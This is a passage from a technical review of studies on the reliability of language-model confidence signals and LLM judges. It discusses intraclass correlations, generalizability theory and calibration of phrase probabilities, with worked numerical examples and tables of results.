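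The two kinds of result are useful for different systems. A company that writes its own prompts and doesn't change them mainly needs to know the effect of ordinary rewording, especially rewording of the confidence question. If strangers write the prompts and gain something when the system trusts or rejects an answer, the worst case matters, and a robustness of 0.99 over ten polite instructions is very little evidence about it.

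## Studies that trace the variance of model scores to its sources

The rewording experiments show how far confidence scores move, but they don't divide the variance of those scores among questions, prompts and repeated runs. An ICC across reworded prompts would partly do this. A short literature search found no study that reports one for stated confidence, token probabilities or semantic entropy, although a longer search might. The closest studies report correlations or counts. Most of the other evidence concerns different numbers that language models produce, chiefly grades for other models' answers. It shows how much a reliability coefficient depends on what the researcher varies, but not how reliable a model's confidence is.

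### The closest evidence on confidence

*Look It Up* (2025), a study of web search by language models, includes a small check of this kind. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answered 100 randomly chosen questions under two prompts. One instructed the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the model and on whether it could search the web.

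This correlation puts a ceiling on the ICC. With two prompts, A and B,

ICC(3,1) = 2 × Cov(A, B) / [Var(A) + Var(B)],

which equals the correlation if the two variances are the same and is closer to zero if they differ. Consistency was therefore at most 0.88 for these questions, and agreement would be lower still if one prompt generally produced higher scores. The two wordings are also very similar, which makes this an easy test. On the other hand, some of the gap between 0.88 and 1 may be sampling noise, which only a second run of the same wording could reveal.

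*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the models' answers fixed and asked for their confidence again in equivalent words. Between 4.0% and 9.1% of the scores crossed 0.8, so a system that accepts answers at that threshold would treat those answers differently. The share of scores that changed by at least 0.2 was in the same range. The paper attributes the crossings to the wording alone, which is right only if asking twice in the same words gives the same score. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so confidence probably varied little between questions. The intraclass correlation could therefore be low even though more than 90% of the scores stayed on the same side of the threshold.

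*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies a signal inside the model Qwen2-7B. The test used a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 817 questions, with every answer written in five ways, mostly by adding an opening such as "To be precise" or "Simply put". A probe trained on the original answers to some questions had an AUROC of 0.926 on the paraphrased answers to other questions. This is good evidence that the probe does not depend on one style of answer. But an added opening is a mild change, and an AUROC for the whole set does not show how much each answer's score moved.

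### Dividing the error among prompts and runs

Classical test theory puts everything that isn't stable into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits that term among its sources, called facets. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) lists raters, test items and testing occasions as typical facets. For an uncertainty signal, the thing measured is the question, and the facets are the prompt and the run.

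Suppose that a confidence score has these variance components (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 100 | The model is stably more confident on some questions than on others |
| Prompt | 25 | Some prompts raise or lower every score |
| Question-by-prompt | 50 | A prompt raises confidence on some questions and lowers it on others |
| Repeated sampling | 75 | The same prompt gives a different score on another run |

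If a shift between prompts counts as error, the reliability of a single call is 100 / 250 = 0.40. If a system averages over p prompts and runs each of them r times, the reliability is

100 / [100 + 25/p + 50/p + 75/(p × r)].

Running one prompt ten times reduces only the last term, from 75 to 7.5, which raises the reliability to 100 / 182.5 = 0.55. Even unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.57. Running ten prompts once each takes the same number of calls but divides all three error terms by ten, which gives a reliability of 100 / 115 = 0.87.

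| Design | Calls | Reliability, prompt shifts counted as error | Reliability, prompt shifts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of one prompt | 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Ten runs of one prompt | 10 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Two runs of each of five prompts | 10 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| One run of each of ten prompts | 10 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The sampling term depends only on the total number of calls. For a fixed budget it is therefore best to use as many prompts as possible, provided that the extra prompts are as good as the first ones. (For semantic entropy with ten answers in a batch, each of the ten-run designs would take a hundred calls.)

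A researcher who tests only one prompt would get a much more favorable result from the same signal. The prompt's general shift adds no variance, and the question-by-prompt effect becomes part of the stable score. The ICC across runs is then

(100 + 50) / (100 + 50 + 75) = 0.67

for a single run, and 0.95 for the mean of ten. The same ten-run average therefore has a reliability of 0.95 across runs and 0.55 across prompts. At a temperature of zero, if that removed all the sampling variance, the first value would be 1 and the second would still be only 0.57.

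To estimate the four components, a researcher has to put every question to the model under every prompt, at least twice. With 50 questions, three prompts and two runs, the components above would on average produce these mean squares:

runs = 75

question-by-prompt = 75 + 2 × 50 = 175

questions = 175 + 3 × 2 × 100 = 775

prompts = 175 + 50 × 2 × 25 = 2,675

In practice, the researcher works backward, computing the mean squares from the data and then solving for the components, starting with the runs. With a single run of each prompt, the first two lines merge into one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that a language model grades, gives this as the reason for running everything three times.

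That paper also shows how the same reasoning applies to other facets. It treats the AI systems on a benchmark as the thing measured, and notes that earlier work treated the test items that way. Some of the error comes from judges that favor particular systems. Only adding judges reduces this error. More test items don't help, just as more runs of one prompt don't reduce the effect of its wording.

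The choice also matters for uncertainty signals, because some summaries of a signal are much more repeatable than others. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 subjects, and a model gets half of them right and has an AUROC of 0.75. A standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.015 for the overall AUROC and 0.11 for a single subject. The overall AUROC would be nearly the same on another 1,000 questions. But if the true AUROCs for the subjects have a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability of the differences between subjects is only 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.11²) = 0.17, so a ranking of subjects by AUROC would be mostly noise.

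A decision study calculates the reliability of designs that nobody has yet run, as in the table of ten-call designs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, replaces an earlier version's single ICC with such a study. The study is meant to show whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both, which a single ICC can't do. However, the reported variance components come from a simpler analysis, in which the only random effect is the combination of model and prompt. Because that analysis estimates only one variance between combinations and one within them, it can show whether more repetitions would help but can't separate the variance due to models from the variance due to prompts.

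*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its three prompts as a sample from a larger population, which is necessary for a claim about wording in general. One prompt is basic, one asks for step-by-step reasoning and one imitates document retrieval. The paper argues that prompts, including their interaction with the models, contribute little variance compared with other sources. Because the prompts differ in strategy as well as wording, a small effect would suggest that paraphrasing alone also matters little. But with only three prompts, the interval around the variance estimate is more informative than the estimate itself.

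All of these calculations use one figure for the noise in a score, but the noise in a probability depends on its level. If Q is a score between 0 and 1 with mean μ, then Q² is never greater than Q, so

Var(Q) = E(Q²) − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

The standard deviation of a score between 0 and 1 can be at most 0.5 when the mean is 0.5, 0.22 when it is 0.95, and 0.10 when it is 0.99, though the real fluctuations may be far smaller. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) draws on earlier measurements of how token probabilities fluctuate between identical runs, and simulates more noise in the middle of the scale than near the ends. If real scores behave this way, the average noise across a mixed set of questions underestimates the noise on doubtful questions, where an accurate score matters most.

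### Judges that repeat themselves

A model judge is a language model that grades the answers of other models. In a pilot study reported in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a judge grade 20 short answers twice against checklists of eight points. It gave the same scores both times, so the reliability coefficient was 1.000. Zhu points out that a bad judge would get the same coefficient if it always repeated its scores.

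The main study varied the checklist points instead of the runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 210 artificial answers to science questions against ten yes-or-no points each, and 180 of its replies were usable. Zhu built the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdicts were known, and the judge got 4.72% of them wrong. The coefficient, KR-20 (Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items), was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

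A perfect judge would also have scored about 0.52, because the coefficient depends mainly on how much the answers differ from one another. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing the spread of the answers. The two real values are nearly equal partly by coincidence. Random errors at the judge's rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.470 on average, but the judge's actual errors clustered within certain answers and questions, which raised it again.

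To find out whether the judge depends on its instructions, Zhu proposes a study with three paraphrases of the scoring instruction. The 210 answers and their checklists would stay the same. The reliability of a score from one phrasing is

Φ = Var(answers) / [Var(answers) + Var(phrasing) + Var(residual)],

which has the same form as the agreement version of the ICC. Zhu has only simulated this study, 200 times for each of four cases:

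| Simulated judge | Phrasing variance | Residual variance | Mean Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing has no effect | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.916 |
| Mild effect | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.886 |
| Large effect | 0.365 | 0.090 | 0.721 |
| No variation between runs, but phrasing matters | 0.177 | 0.000 | 0.865 |

(The variance of the answers is about 1 in each case.) The judge in the last row would get 1.000 in any test that only repeats one prompt, but its reliability across phrasings averages 0.865. A single study with only three phrasings might miss this, because the middle 90% of the simulated values ran from 0.667 to 0.988. This judge is simpler than a real one. Zhu's claim that a judge with no variation between runs has no residual variance holds only if a new phrasing shifts the scores of all answers equally. A phrasing that makes the judge harsher on some answers and more lenient on others would add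 to the residual even if the judge never varied between runs.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated the same prompt far more often. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini both scored two answers to each of 29 questions from 1 to 10, with 50 runs per answer at a temperature of 1. Across runs, ICC(2,1) was 0.575 for GPT-4o mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1 mini. Both judges are old models from the same provider.

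These values are low partly because the answers were similar in quality. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, and their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4. Over both judges, the variance within questions was 0.359, or 44.7% of the total, which leaves about 0.444 between questions. These variances correspond to standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.67 points. With twice the standard deviation between questions and the same noise within them, the ICC would have been 1.776 / (1.776 + 0.359) = 0.83. The noise of 0.60 points is a better guide than the ICC to how these judges might behave on other answers, although the noise might be larger in a less crowded part of the scale.

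By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of 50 runs would have a reliability of about 0.985 even for GPT-4o mini. That value applies only to Yagubyan's prompt. In a separate test on ten questions, the judges picked the better of two answers under two prompt templates, with 20 runs for each. The majority verdict changed with the template in 5 of 20 cases. Chance probably doesn't explain all five changes, because in the main experiment a majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time. But the 25% rate is a rough estimate (95% interval 9% to 49%), and the second template also contained step-by-step instructions, so the templates differed in more than wording.

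Yagubyan's comparisons also show how easily a judge's inconsistency can be confused with the effect of answer order. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the majority verdict for their question. Yagubyan describes this as the same judge changing its verdict on the same input, but the order of the two answers varied randomly between runs, and GPT-4o mini tended to prefer the first answer. At a temperature of zero, the share of dissenting runs fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to small variations in the provider's computation, but answer order could also explain some of it if the order was still random. Recording answer order as a separate facet would show how much of the disagreement it explains.

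Reliability estimates can depend on the coefficient even when the source of variation is the same. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* had several models grade clinical summaries five times against a rubric. The ICC was at least 0.88 for every model and prompt, but Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement on categories beyond chance, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. Mistral Large had an ICC of 0.92 and a kappa of 0.66 when the prompt contained no examples. Kappa counts every change of category as a disagreement, whereas the ICC gives little weight to small changes if the summaries differ widely. If a system acts on categories such as "low" and "high" confidence, its evaluation should therefore also include a measure of agreement on those categories.

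*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* allows the most direct comparison between runs and wordings. The study collected repeated ratings from its models at a temperature of 0.7. For a single answer, the median ICC across repeats was 0.93, and individual models ranged from 0.53 (Phi-4-mini) to 0.96 (Qwen3-Next). For the mean of the repeats, the median was 0.99. The study calculated 56 asymmetry scores from these ratings, one for each combination of model and rating dimension, and then recalculated them from parts of the data.

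| What differed between the two sets of asymmetry scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Even-numbered or odd-numbered repeats | 0.98 |
| Prompt template | 0.53 on average (0.34 to 0.73) |
| English or Chinese prompt | 0.56 |

A study that only repeated its prompts would have found these scores almost perfectly reliable. The average correlation between templates suggests a reliability of around 0.5 across wordings. If the templates are comparable, averaging over four of them would raise this to about 0.82, and further repeats would add almost nothing. (One template agreed less well with the others, so they may not be comparable.)

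### When wording matters less than the examples

Wording is sometimes the smaller source of error. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied scores for features, which are patterns that researchers extract from a model's internal activity in the hope that each stands for one concept. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation of it, such as "mathematical formulas". Another model uses the explanation to predict how the feature responds to a set of texts. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's score.

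The thing measured here is the feature, and van der Ben and colleagues varied four other things in turn: the random draw of example texts, the collection the texts came from, the model that wrote the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. For about 250 features of Pythia-160M, a small open model, they obtained these ICCs, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| What varied | Simulation score | Detection score |
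|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples (5 draws) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.23) |
| Text collection (4) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) |
| Explaining model (2) | 0.57 (0.36 to 0.73) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.85) |
| Wording of the explanation (4 versions) | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.93) | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.90) |

The simulation score is the correlation between the feature's predicted and actual activity, and the detection score is the AUROC for picking out the texts that activate it. The simulation score is completely unreliable across draws but has good reliability across wordings on Koo and Li's scale. The larger model Apertus-8B shows the same contrast, with intraclass correlations of −0.05 across draws and 0.93 across wordings.

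The high values for wording come from a mild test, because the paraphrases changed the explanation given to the scoring model but not the instructions around it. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and did the scoring, and van der Ben and colleagues warn that this may make wording seem to matter less than it does. The low values for text collections partly reflect real differences between the collections, since a feature may respond to prose and not to computer code. But reliability was also poor between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is less plausible.

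It isn't clear which ICC van der Ben and colleagues computed. They label the last three rows of the table ICC(2,1) but describe the conditions as fixed, which in Shrout and Fleiss's notation belongs to ICC(3,1). The label may still be right, because McGraw and Wong allow an agreement coefficient for fixed conditions, with the same formula as ICC(2,1). Van der Ben and colleagues define the ICC only as the ratio of variance between features to total variance, which fits either version. Which version they used could matter for the text collections, because the mean simulation score was 0.71 on one and 0.57 on another.

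For the draws, van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way version, ICC(1,1), reasoning that each draw is a fresh random sample. If each feature's examples were drawn independently, the mean score over more than 200 features should hardly change from one draw to the next. Yet four of the five draws had mean simulation scores of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52 and 0.08. Something common to all the features in a draw must have shifted their scores, and such shifts make the one-way ICC too low, or even negative. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative ICC to mean that the rankings of features agree less than chance would predict. The shifts explain only part of the result, because a shift common to all features does not change their ranking, yet the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another little more than random selection would produce.

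Results for one feature suggest that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring, not from the explanations. All five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues could reach this conclusion because they had recorded the explanation separately from the score.

van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance came from each source, and concluded that the choices made in scoring matter more than the design of the tool that extracts the features. The exact shares are doubtful. For the simulation score on Pythia-160M, their text attributes 59% of the variance to the draws, while their appendix gives 50%. The shares in the appendix add up to about 100% without the features themselves, so they can't be shares of the total variance. The statistical model also has no interaction terms, even though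 the ICCs suggest that different draws suit different features. The general conclusion does not depend on these details, because the tool's design accounts for no more than 15% in any row of the appendix.

### One reading or an average

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested whether GPT-4o audio and two Gemini models can judge a caller's state, such as emotion or engagement, from recordings of call-center conversations. They distinguished the reliability of a single score, ICC(3,1), from that of an average, ICC(3,k). Only 31 of 213 measures met their criteria. They conclude that a measure with unstable single scores shouldn't guide a system that adapts during a call, even if its average is stable, but that it can still be useful for analyzing calls afterwards.

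Averaging can make a measure reliable even when its single scores are noisy. A live system could make ten calls to the model at once and average the results, but that costs ten times as much as a single call. If all ten calls use the same prompt, the averaged ICC accounts only for variation between runs.

Other studies have found single ratings much more repeatable. Krzemińska and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 rated the personalities of 226 public figures ten times, with ICCs of 0.95 to 0.98. Public figures differ widely, and many of them appear in the model's training data, so these values don't apply to unknown callers in similar conversations. Krzemińska and colleagues also plan to use ICC(3,1) to compare different models with each other. Using a consistency coefficient matters more there than for repeated runs, because one model may rate all callers as angrier than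 another does.

Collodel (2026), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the transcripts of 293 European Central Bank press conferences from 1998 to 2026. For each one, the model simulated 30 traders with different attitudes to risk, biases and ways of reading the news, and forecast interest rates for each trader. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the 30 forecasts, averaged over ten runs at a temperature of 1 to make it more stable.

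This score measures how differently the invented traders react to the same text. It is a spread, like semantic entropy, but it doesn't measure how unsure the model is about an answer. Collodel sends one request per conference, so the model writes all the traders in a run together and may produce as much disagreement as it predicts from the transcript. That would be acceptable for Collodel's purpose, which is to predict how far market interest rates will swing after a conference. The score's rank correlation with the actual swings was about 0.5, with a high of 0.53 for two-year rates.

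That correlation gives a lower bound on the reliability of the ten-run average. A correlation with a fixed outcome cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, so the reliability must be at least about 0.53² = 0.28. This rule is for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate here. The bound is weak, because the average could reach 0.28 even if a single run had a reliability of only 0.04. It also applies only to Collodel's prompt, since any effect of the wording that repeats on every run is part of the stable score.

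Collodel reports that the results are robust to changes in the prompt and the model. An ICC across prompts can also be a lower bound, if the study uses fewer runs per prompt than the score does in practice. With the variance components of the confidence example, the ICC across prompts is 0.40 with one run per prompt and 0.55 with ten, although the effect of the wording is the same. A researcher who tests single runs but plans to use ten-run averages would therefore overestimate how sensitive the signal will be to wording.

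## Studies that compare a repeatable signal with a known answer or a second signal

Repetition and rewording cannot reveal a bias that is the same every time. To find it, researchers must compare the signal with something else, such as the correct probability, the correct answer or a second signal. Correct probabilities are the strictest standard, but they are rarely available for real questions. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) therefore built artificial cases in which they can be calculated exactly.

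### From phrases to probabilities over states

A language model assigns probabilities to phrases, but a doctor wants to know the probability that a patient's case is urgent. Dixon connects the two with a "semantic map", a list drawn up in advance that assigns each phrase to a state. In an invented example, two prompts present the same patient record in different ways:

| Phrase | State | First prompt | Second prompt |
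|---|---|---|---|
| "Urgent review" | Urgent | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| "Immediate escalation" | Urgent | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| "Routine follow-up" | Routine | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The second prompt moves a quarter of the probability from one phrase to another and changes which urgent phrase is most likely. But both phrases mean the same thing, so the total probability of "urgent" is 0.60 under each prompt.

Phrases that express none of the states go into a separate category. If that category holds 5% of the probability, the method divides the other probabilities by 0.95 so that they add up to 1, and reports the 5% separately. Semantic entropy also groups answers by meaning, but in this method the researcher chooses the groups beforehand and records the probability that falls outside them.

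The grouped probabilities still describe the model's language. A probability of 0.60 for urgent phrases need not mean that 60% of such patients are urgent cases. The last step is therefore to calibrate the grouped probabilities on cases with a known posterior, which is the probability of each state given the evidence. If p is a grouped probability, π is the correct one, and K is a state chosen for reference, the calibration in Dixon's experiments has the form

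log(π_k / π_K) = a_k + Σ_j b_kj log(p_j / p_K).

The constants a_k correct a general preference for some phrases over others, and the coefficients b_kj correct probabilities that are too extreme or too even. The correction works only if cases with different correct probabilities also produce different phrase probabilities, because a formula gives the same output for identical inputs.

### Error that repetition does not remove

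In the controlled experiment, Dixon generated scenarios with three possible states from a known probability model. GPT-4.1 mini and what appears to be GPT-4o mini (the paper prints "GPT-4.0-mini") responded with one of three codes, and Dixon read the probability of each code. Each model received 520 scenarios. Dixon used 240 to fit the calibration, 180 to check it and set error margins, and 100 for the final test. Dixon gave each model every scenario five times, with the same prompt and deterministic settings.

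For each scenario, the squared error splits exactly into two parts:

mean of (estimate − truth)² = mean of (estimate − average estimate)² + (average estimate − truth)².

The first part is variation between repeats, and the second is the error that remains after averaging them. (The estimates are lists of probabilities, so Dixon measures the distances between their logarithms.)

| Squared error on the 100 test scenarios | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
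|---|---|---|
| Variation between repeats | 0.069 (1.79%) | 0.024 (0.72%) |
| Stable error | 3.790 (98.21%) | 3.252 (99.28%) |
| Total | 3.859 | 3.276 |

Almost all of the error persists across repeats. Averaging an unlimited number of repeats would reduce the error of a single estimate by only about 2% for GPT-4.1 mini and 1% for GPT-4o mini. These figures allow for the small amount of noise that remains in an average of five repeats.

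These percentages are shares of error, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't produce an intraclass correlation (ICC). An ICC compares the variation between repeats with the variation between scenarios, and the table doesn't include the variation between scenarios. For GPT-4.1 mini, the variance between repeats is about 0.086 after the usual correction for five readings. If the stable estimates also had a variance of 0.086 across scenarios, the ICC would be 0.50, and if they had a variance of 8.6, it would be 0.99. Either value is compatible with 1.79% of the error coming from repetition.

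The small variation between repeats is unsurprising because Dixon read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. All five repeats also used the same wording, so the stable error includes any effect of that wording.

The stable error is smaller than it may look, because distances between logarithms give great weight to small probabilities. If the correct probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, an estimate of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% has a squared distance of 3.7. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is less sensitive to such differences. By that measure, the average error was about 0.04 for both models, where the maximum is 0.69 with natural logarithms. Dixon also put an error margin around each estimate that should contain the correct probabilities in 90% of new cases. It did so in 94% of the test cases for GPT-4.1 mini and 90% for GPT-4o mini.

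Calibration may not be able to remove some of the stable error. Dixon looked for pairs of scenarios with different correct probabilities but almost the same code probabilities, and found at least one for each model. So although the calibration works on average over scenarios like these, it can fail badly on particular ones.

### Entropy before and after calibration

Dixon's data also show that a repeatable signal may reveal little about uncertainty. The code probabilities hardly changed from run to run, so their entropy before calibration was probably very repeatable. But it had a correlation of about −0.001 with the entropy of the correct probabilities, so it did not indicate which scenarios were uncertain. After calibration the correlation was 0.742.

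Calibration can recover information that raw entropy misses. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the model's log odds for A are always twice the correct log odds plus 3. When the correct probability of A is 50%, the model gives 95%, so its entropy is low in the most uncertain case. When the correct probability is 18%, the model gives about 50%, so its entropy is near its maximum. Subtracting 3 from the model's log odds and halving the result would always give the correct log odds, and therefore the correct probability. Raw entropy misses this information because it peaks when the model's probabilities are even rather than when the correct probabilities are.

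A researcher who has only the raw entropy cannot make this correction, because entropy does not record which state the model favors. Finding the 3 and the 2 also requires cases with known probabilities.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the evidence

Dixon proves a limit on how much rewording a prompt can change the state probabilities. Let d be the total variation distance between the phrase probabilities under two prompts (half the sum of the absolute differences). Let m be the smaller of the two prompts' shares of probability that fall on the listed states. The state probabilities then differ by at most 2d/m. If d = 0.01 and all phrases express a listed state, then m = 1 and the limit is 0.02. If only a fifth of the probability falls on the listed states under one of the prompts, then m = 0.2 and the limit rises to 0.10.

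The actual change can be much smaller than the limit. In the patient example, d is 0.25, which allows a change of up to 0.50, but the state probabilities don't change at all. The theorem applies before calibration, and a steep calibration formula can then magnify the change. Experiments are needed to measure how much rewording matters in practice.

Dixon tested this on 24 scenarios with two repeats each, and set a tolerance for the Jensen–Shannon divergence in advance.

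| Change to the prompt | Within tolerance, GPT-4.1 mini | Within tolerance, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | 70.8% | 81.3% |

Reordering and paraphrasing the prompt both preserve its information, but reordering changed the estimates more. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain this, because the estimates varied little between repeats in the main experiment. Testing only paraphrases would have made the method look almost invariant.

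With only 24 scenarios, even if all of them stay within the tolerance, the result supports only the claim, at the 5% level, that at least 88% of such scenarios would do so. The two repeats add little evidence because repeats of the same scenario were nearly identical.

The estimates responded to changes in the evidence. Removing evidence raised the average Jensen–Shannon error by 0.173 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.200 for GPT-4o mini, several times the usual error of about 0.04. Removing the prior probabilities of the states, or their detailed definitions, had no clear effect on average. The correct answer depends on the prior, so either the models made little use of it or the study was too small to detect an effect.

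Another test, with 12 scenarios per model, compared an irrelevant administrative sentence with contradictory evidence. The irrelevant sentence moved the code probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.047 and 0.072 in the two models, compared with 0.174 and 0.258 for the contradictory evidence. The contradictory evidence moved the calibrated estimate in the right direction in 95.8% of repeats for GPT-4.1 mini and in all repeats for GPT-4o mini.

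Dixon also compared phrase probabilities with probabilities stated in the same model's answers. The task was to classify 200 short market commentaries as favorable to investment risk, unfavorable, mixed or unclear. The phrase probabilities gave the correct category for 88.5% of the texts, and the stated probabilities did so for 81.5%. The 95% interval for this difference of 7 percentage points is wide, from 1.1 to 12.6, because the texts come from only 60 separate groups. The correct categories were judgments made under written definitions and checked by hand, so they are less certain than the calculated probabilities in the controlled experiment.

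These results come from a single author and two small OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025. The controlled experiment also restricted the models to three codes, which are very different from ordinary prose. A phrase list used to classify free text could assign some phrases to the wrong state, and Dixon notes that repeating the measurement would only reproduce the mistake.

### Stated confidence at the top of the scale

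Stated probabilities did worse than phrase probabilities in Dixon's comparison, and stated probabilities from smaller open models can be nearly constant. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, including a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. Each model always chose the most probable token and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 after the answer.

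Cacioli registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| On average, a model gives more than 60% of its answers a confidence of 95 or higher | 91.7% |
| At least four of the seven models fail a validity screen | All seven failed |
| At least two of those that fail do better with verbal categories | None did |
| Token probabilities predict less than 20% of the variance in stated confidence | Confirmed; the median was 6% |

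(Cacioli dropped another hypothesis before registration, because a model without instruction tuning would not state a confidence at all.)

The validity screen sorts confidence scores into high (50 or more) and low, and compares them with correctness. A model fails if more than 95% of its scores are on the same side, or if it gives high confidence to at least 95% of its wrong answers and the confidence interval is narrow enough. Two models gave no score below 50 in over 500 answers. Cacioli describes their confidence as a constant, which overstates the result because a model whose scores ranged from 60 to 100 would also fail. The AUROC was between 0.527 and 0.683 across the seven models, so the scores contained some information about correctness.

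The fourth result is weaker than it sounds, because when nearly all the scores are the same, there is hardly any variance to predict. Token probabilities would then do badly even if they reflected the model's uncertainty well. In one model, the predictions were much worse than guessing the average confidence every time.

Cacioli excluded any combination of model and response format in which more than 30% of the replies could not be read by a program. This rule excluded none of the numerical results, but unreadable replies were more common among correct answers (18.8%) than among incorrect ones (10.1%), so leaving them out could bias the results. Cacioli repeated the analysis counting every unreadable reply as showing no variation, which raised the average share at the top from 91.7% to 92.7%.

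Cacioli also changed the response format, replacing the numerical scale with ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy was between 59% and 76% with the numerical scale, but with the categories five models got only 0.2% to 4.2% of the questions right. (Cacioli counts six models in the abstract, but the detailed results show five.) The other two produced so many unreadable replies that the exclusion rule applied.

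The prompt may explain this collapse. As printed, it instructs the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above", without explanation, but the model has not answered yet and the prompt contains no instruction to answer. Many models may therefore have returned only a category. The experiment shows that a new format can disrupt the task, but not whether categories are better or worse than numbers when the model answers first.

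### How saturation affects each check

Cacioli did not reword the numerical prompt, but an invented example shows what rewording could do. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions under two versions of the prompt. Under each, it gives 92 answers a confidence of 95 and the other eight a confidence of 70. Only two questions get 70 both times, so from the first prompt to the second, six questions fall from 95 to 70 and six others rise from 70 to 95.

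The ICC is only 0.18, because the two prompts mostly produce lower confidence on different questions. By the other measures, the signal looks stable. Its mean doesn't change, 88 of the 100 scores are identical under both prompts, and the average standard deviation within a question is 1.5 points. That is a robustness of 0.985 on Xia and colleagues' scale, about the same as they found for verbalized confidence.

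If the same eight questions had the lower score under both prompts, the ICC would be 1. Saturation makes the ICC depend on a few questions, and lowers it when the lower-scoring questions differ between prompts.

Neither result would make the signal very informative. Suppose the model gets 68 answers right and 32 wrong. In the best case, all eight of the lower scores go to wrong answers. A quarter of the wrong answers then score below every correct answer, and the other 24 tie with the correct answers, so the AUROC is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The signal can't separate those 24 errors from correct answers even if it is perfectly invariant and has an ICC of 1. If the lower scores fell on right and wrong answers at the same rate, the AUROC would be 0.5.

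Rescaling the scores cannot separate answers that have the same score. Averaging over models recovered some information in Cacioli's data, where the average confidence of the seven models had a rank correlation of 0.50 with how easy a question was. However, the average describes the question rather than any one model's uncertainty about it.

### Confidence and correctness compared with chance

Token probabilities do not have this ceiling. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli measured how well these probabilities indicate whether an answer is correct in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 TriviaQA questions and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 answers in total. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

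The main measure is normalized metacognitive information:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness, or how uncertain an observer would be about whether an answer is right without seeing the confidence score. I is the mutual information, the amount by which the score reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if confidence fully determines it. Cacioli sorted the scores into eight bins to calculate the ratio.

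The estimate needs a baseline because chance alone makes mutual information positive in any finite sample. Cacioli shuffled the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times, which breaks any link with correctness, and subtracted the average result from the estimate. By a standard approximation, this correction is about 0.001 with 5,000 questions and eight bins. It would be about 0.05 with 100 questions, so a useless score could appear to explain 5% of the uncertainty.

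| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | AUROC on TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

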